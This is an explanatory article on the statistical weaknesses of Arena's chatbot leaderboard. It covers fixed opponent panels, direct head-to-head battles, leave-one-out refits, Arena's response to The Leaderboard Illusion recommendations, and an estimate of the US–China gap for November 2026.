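Rankings without scores have the same problem when the head-to-head results form a cycle, because no order then agrees with all of them. Arrow's theorem of 1950 shows more generally that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining voters' rankings can always follow unanimous preferences, order each pair by the votes on that pair alone, and avoid letting one voter decide everything.

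A better rating rule can remove the effect of exact copies but not of genuinely new models. But Arena can control which opponents count toward a rating and report how much that choice changes the results.

### A fixed panel of opponents

Arena could choose perhaps 20 models, keep them available for battles, and score every other model only on its results against them. Adding a new model would then not change any other model's score, and a lab could not change its competitors' scores by entering ten versions of one model.

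The choice of panel would still affect the gaps. In the four-model example, A leads B by 77 points against a panel of C alone, and B leads A by 206 against a panel of D alone. If the panel includes both with equal weight, B leads by about 65. Arena would gain stability, since the same panel would apply to every model and would not change from month to month.

A panel also becomes less informative as new models improve. Once a new model leads a panel member by 400 points, each vote between them provides only about a third as much information as a vote in an even match. Visitors would also have to read more answers from weak models, which Arena has tried to avoid. Open-weight models would be the safest members because labs can withdraw closed ones, and Arena requires labs to keep a newly listed model's API accessible for only 30 days. When replacing the panel, Arena would need to run the old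 and new panels side by side for a while and publish both sets of scores.

### Direct battles

The simplest way to test a claim about two particular models is to compare them directly. Their head-to-head win rate doesn't depend on any other model, though it still depends on the voters and prompts.

Bakshi and colleagues give an example with two versions of a model from the Chinese company 01.AI. Based on the ordinary scores, Yi-Large-preview had a 55% chance of beating Yi-Large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive battles. The sampling error on the 65% is about 6 percentage points either way, so the scores were probably wrong about this pair. They picked the pair as an illustration, and most pairs will show a smaller gap between predicted and actual win rates.

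With the 260 decisive votes from their simulation, the measured win rate has a typical error of 3 percentage points, or a 95% interval of about 6 points either way. Collecting that many votes takes 400 battles if 35% of battles end in ties. At that tie rate, a model with a 39-point lead on Arena wins 58.6% of the decisive votes, and a sample of 260 would detect its lead about four times in five. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way takes about 2,400 decisive votes.

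Arena could easily collect 260 votes for each of the handful of pairs that people quote. Doing the same for all 91,000 pairs would take nearly 24 million votes, so direct records can't replace the leaderboard.

### Scores with each model left out

Arena could also refit the scores with each model removed in turn and publish the range of every important gap. In the four-model example, B leads A by 9 points in the full pool and by 36 without C, but A leads B by 48 without D. That range would show readers that the votes don't establish which of the two is better, however narrow the confidence intervals are.

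On Arena itself, removing one ordinary model would hardly change most gaps. Removing a whole family of models at a time would be more informative, since related models can share the same quirks. Refitting the ratings after each removal requires no new votes, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues have shown that influence functions can identify the removals most likely to matter.

Arena has published its ranking code and writes that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data", but it releases only a fraction of the votes. Outside researchers can test the method on that sample, but only Arena can recompute the gaps on the live leaderboard.

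### What Arena has adopted

*The Leaderboard Illusion* made five recommendations in 2025 and called all of them urgent. The table compares them with the policy in force in late October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule in late October 2026 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including those of private variants | Arena sends the score to the lab and removes the variant | No |
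| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three per lab at a time | Labs may test multiple variants if Arena has capacity | No |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire models for reasons such as age, access, price and quality, with no shares by licence | No |
| Choose pairs by the uncertainty rule published in 2024 | Public models have "typically uniform" chances, with adjustments | No |
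| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list, and its changelog refers readers to updates on GitHub | Yes |

In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised only the last of these. Arena labels the scores of privately tested models, but the label doesn't include the number of variants a lab tried.

Publishing every variant's score would fill that gap, but a lab might not want rivals to see its failed experiments, and might test fewer models on Arena as a result. Arena would then lose early access to models that attract visitors. Labs would lose less if Arena waited until the final model was out and then published the scores under code names, with the name of the lab. Readers could still see how many variants the winner had beaten and by how much.

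The recommendation on sampling deserves more attention than it has had. The 2024 rule favours pairs with few votes, whose individual votes count most under Arena's present weighting. More battles within these pairs would make the scores more precise without giving any lab special treatment. Retiring an equal share of models from each licence type would improve the scores less, because it controls how many models of each type remain, not which links between models survive.

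### The November gap between the United States and China

The figures for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026 are complete enough to show what a careful report of a national gap could look like:

On Arena's text leaderboard, the best American model was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the best Chinese model was Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their scores imply that Gemini would win 55.6% of battles between them, with ties counted as half wins (95% interval 54% to 57%). Gemini's score is based on 4,262 votes and Kimi's on 44,364. If we leave out Google's models, the best American model would win 53.3% of battles against Kimi K3. If we leave out Kimi K3 instead, Gemini would win 56.2% of battles against the next-best Chinese model. On the web development leaderboard, the best American model would win about 60% of battles against the best Chinese model.

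The two alternative figures use the published scores and change only which models represent each country. A full version would refit the scores without each lab's models and report the number of private variants behind each of the two models and the result of their direct battles. Arena could add all of this from its own records.
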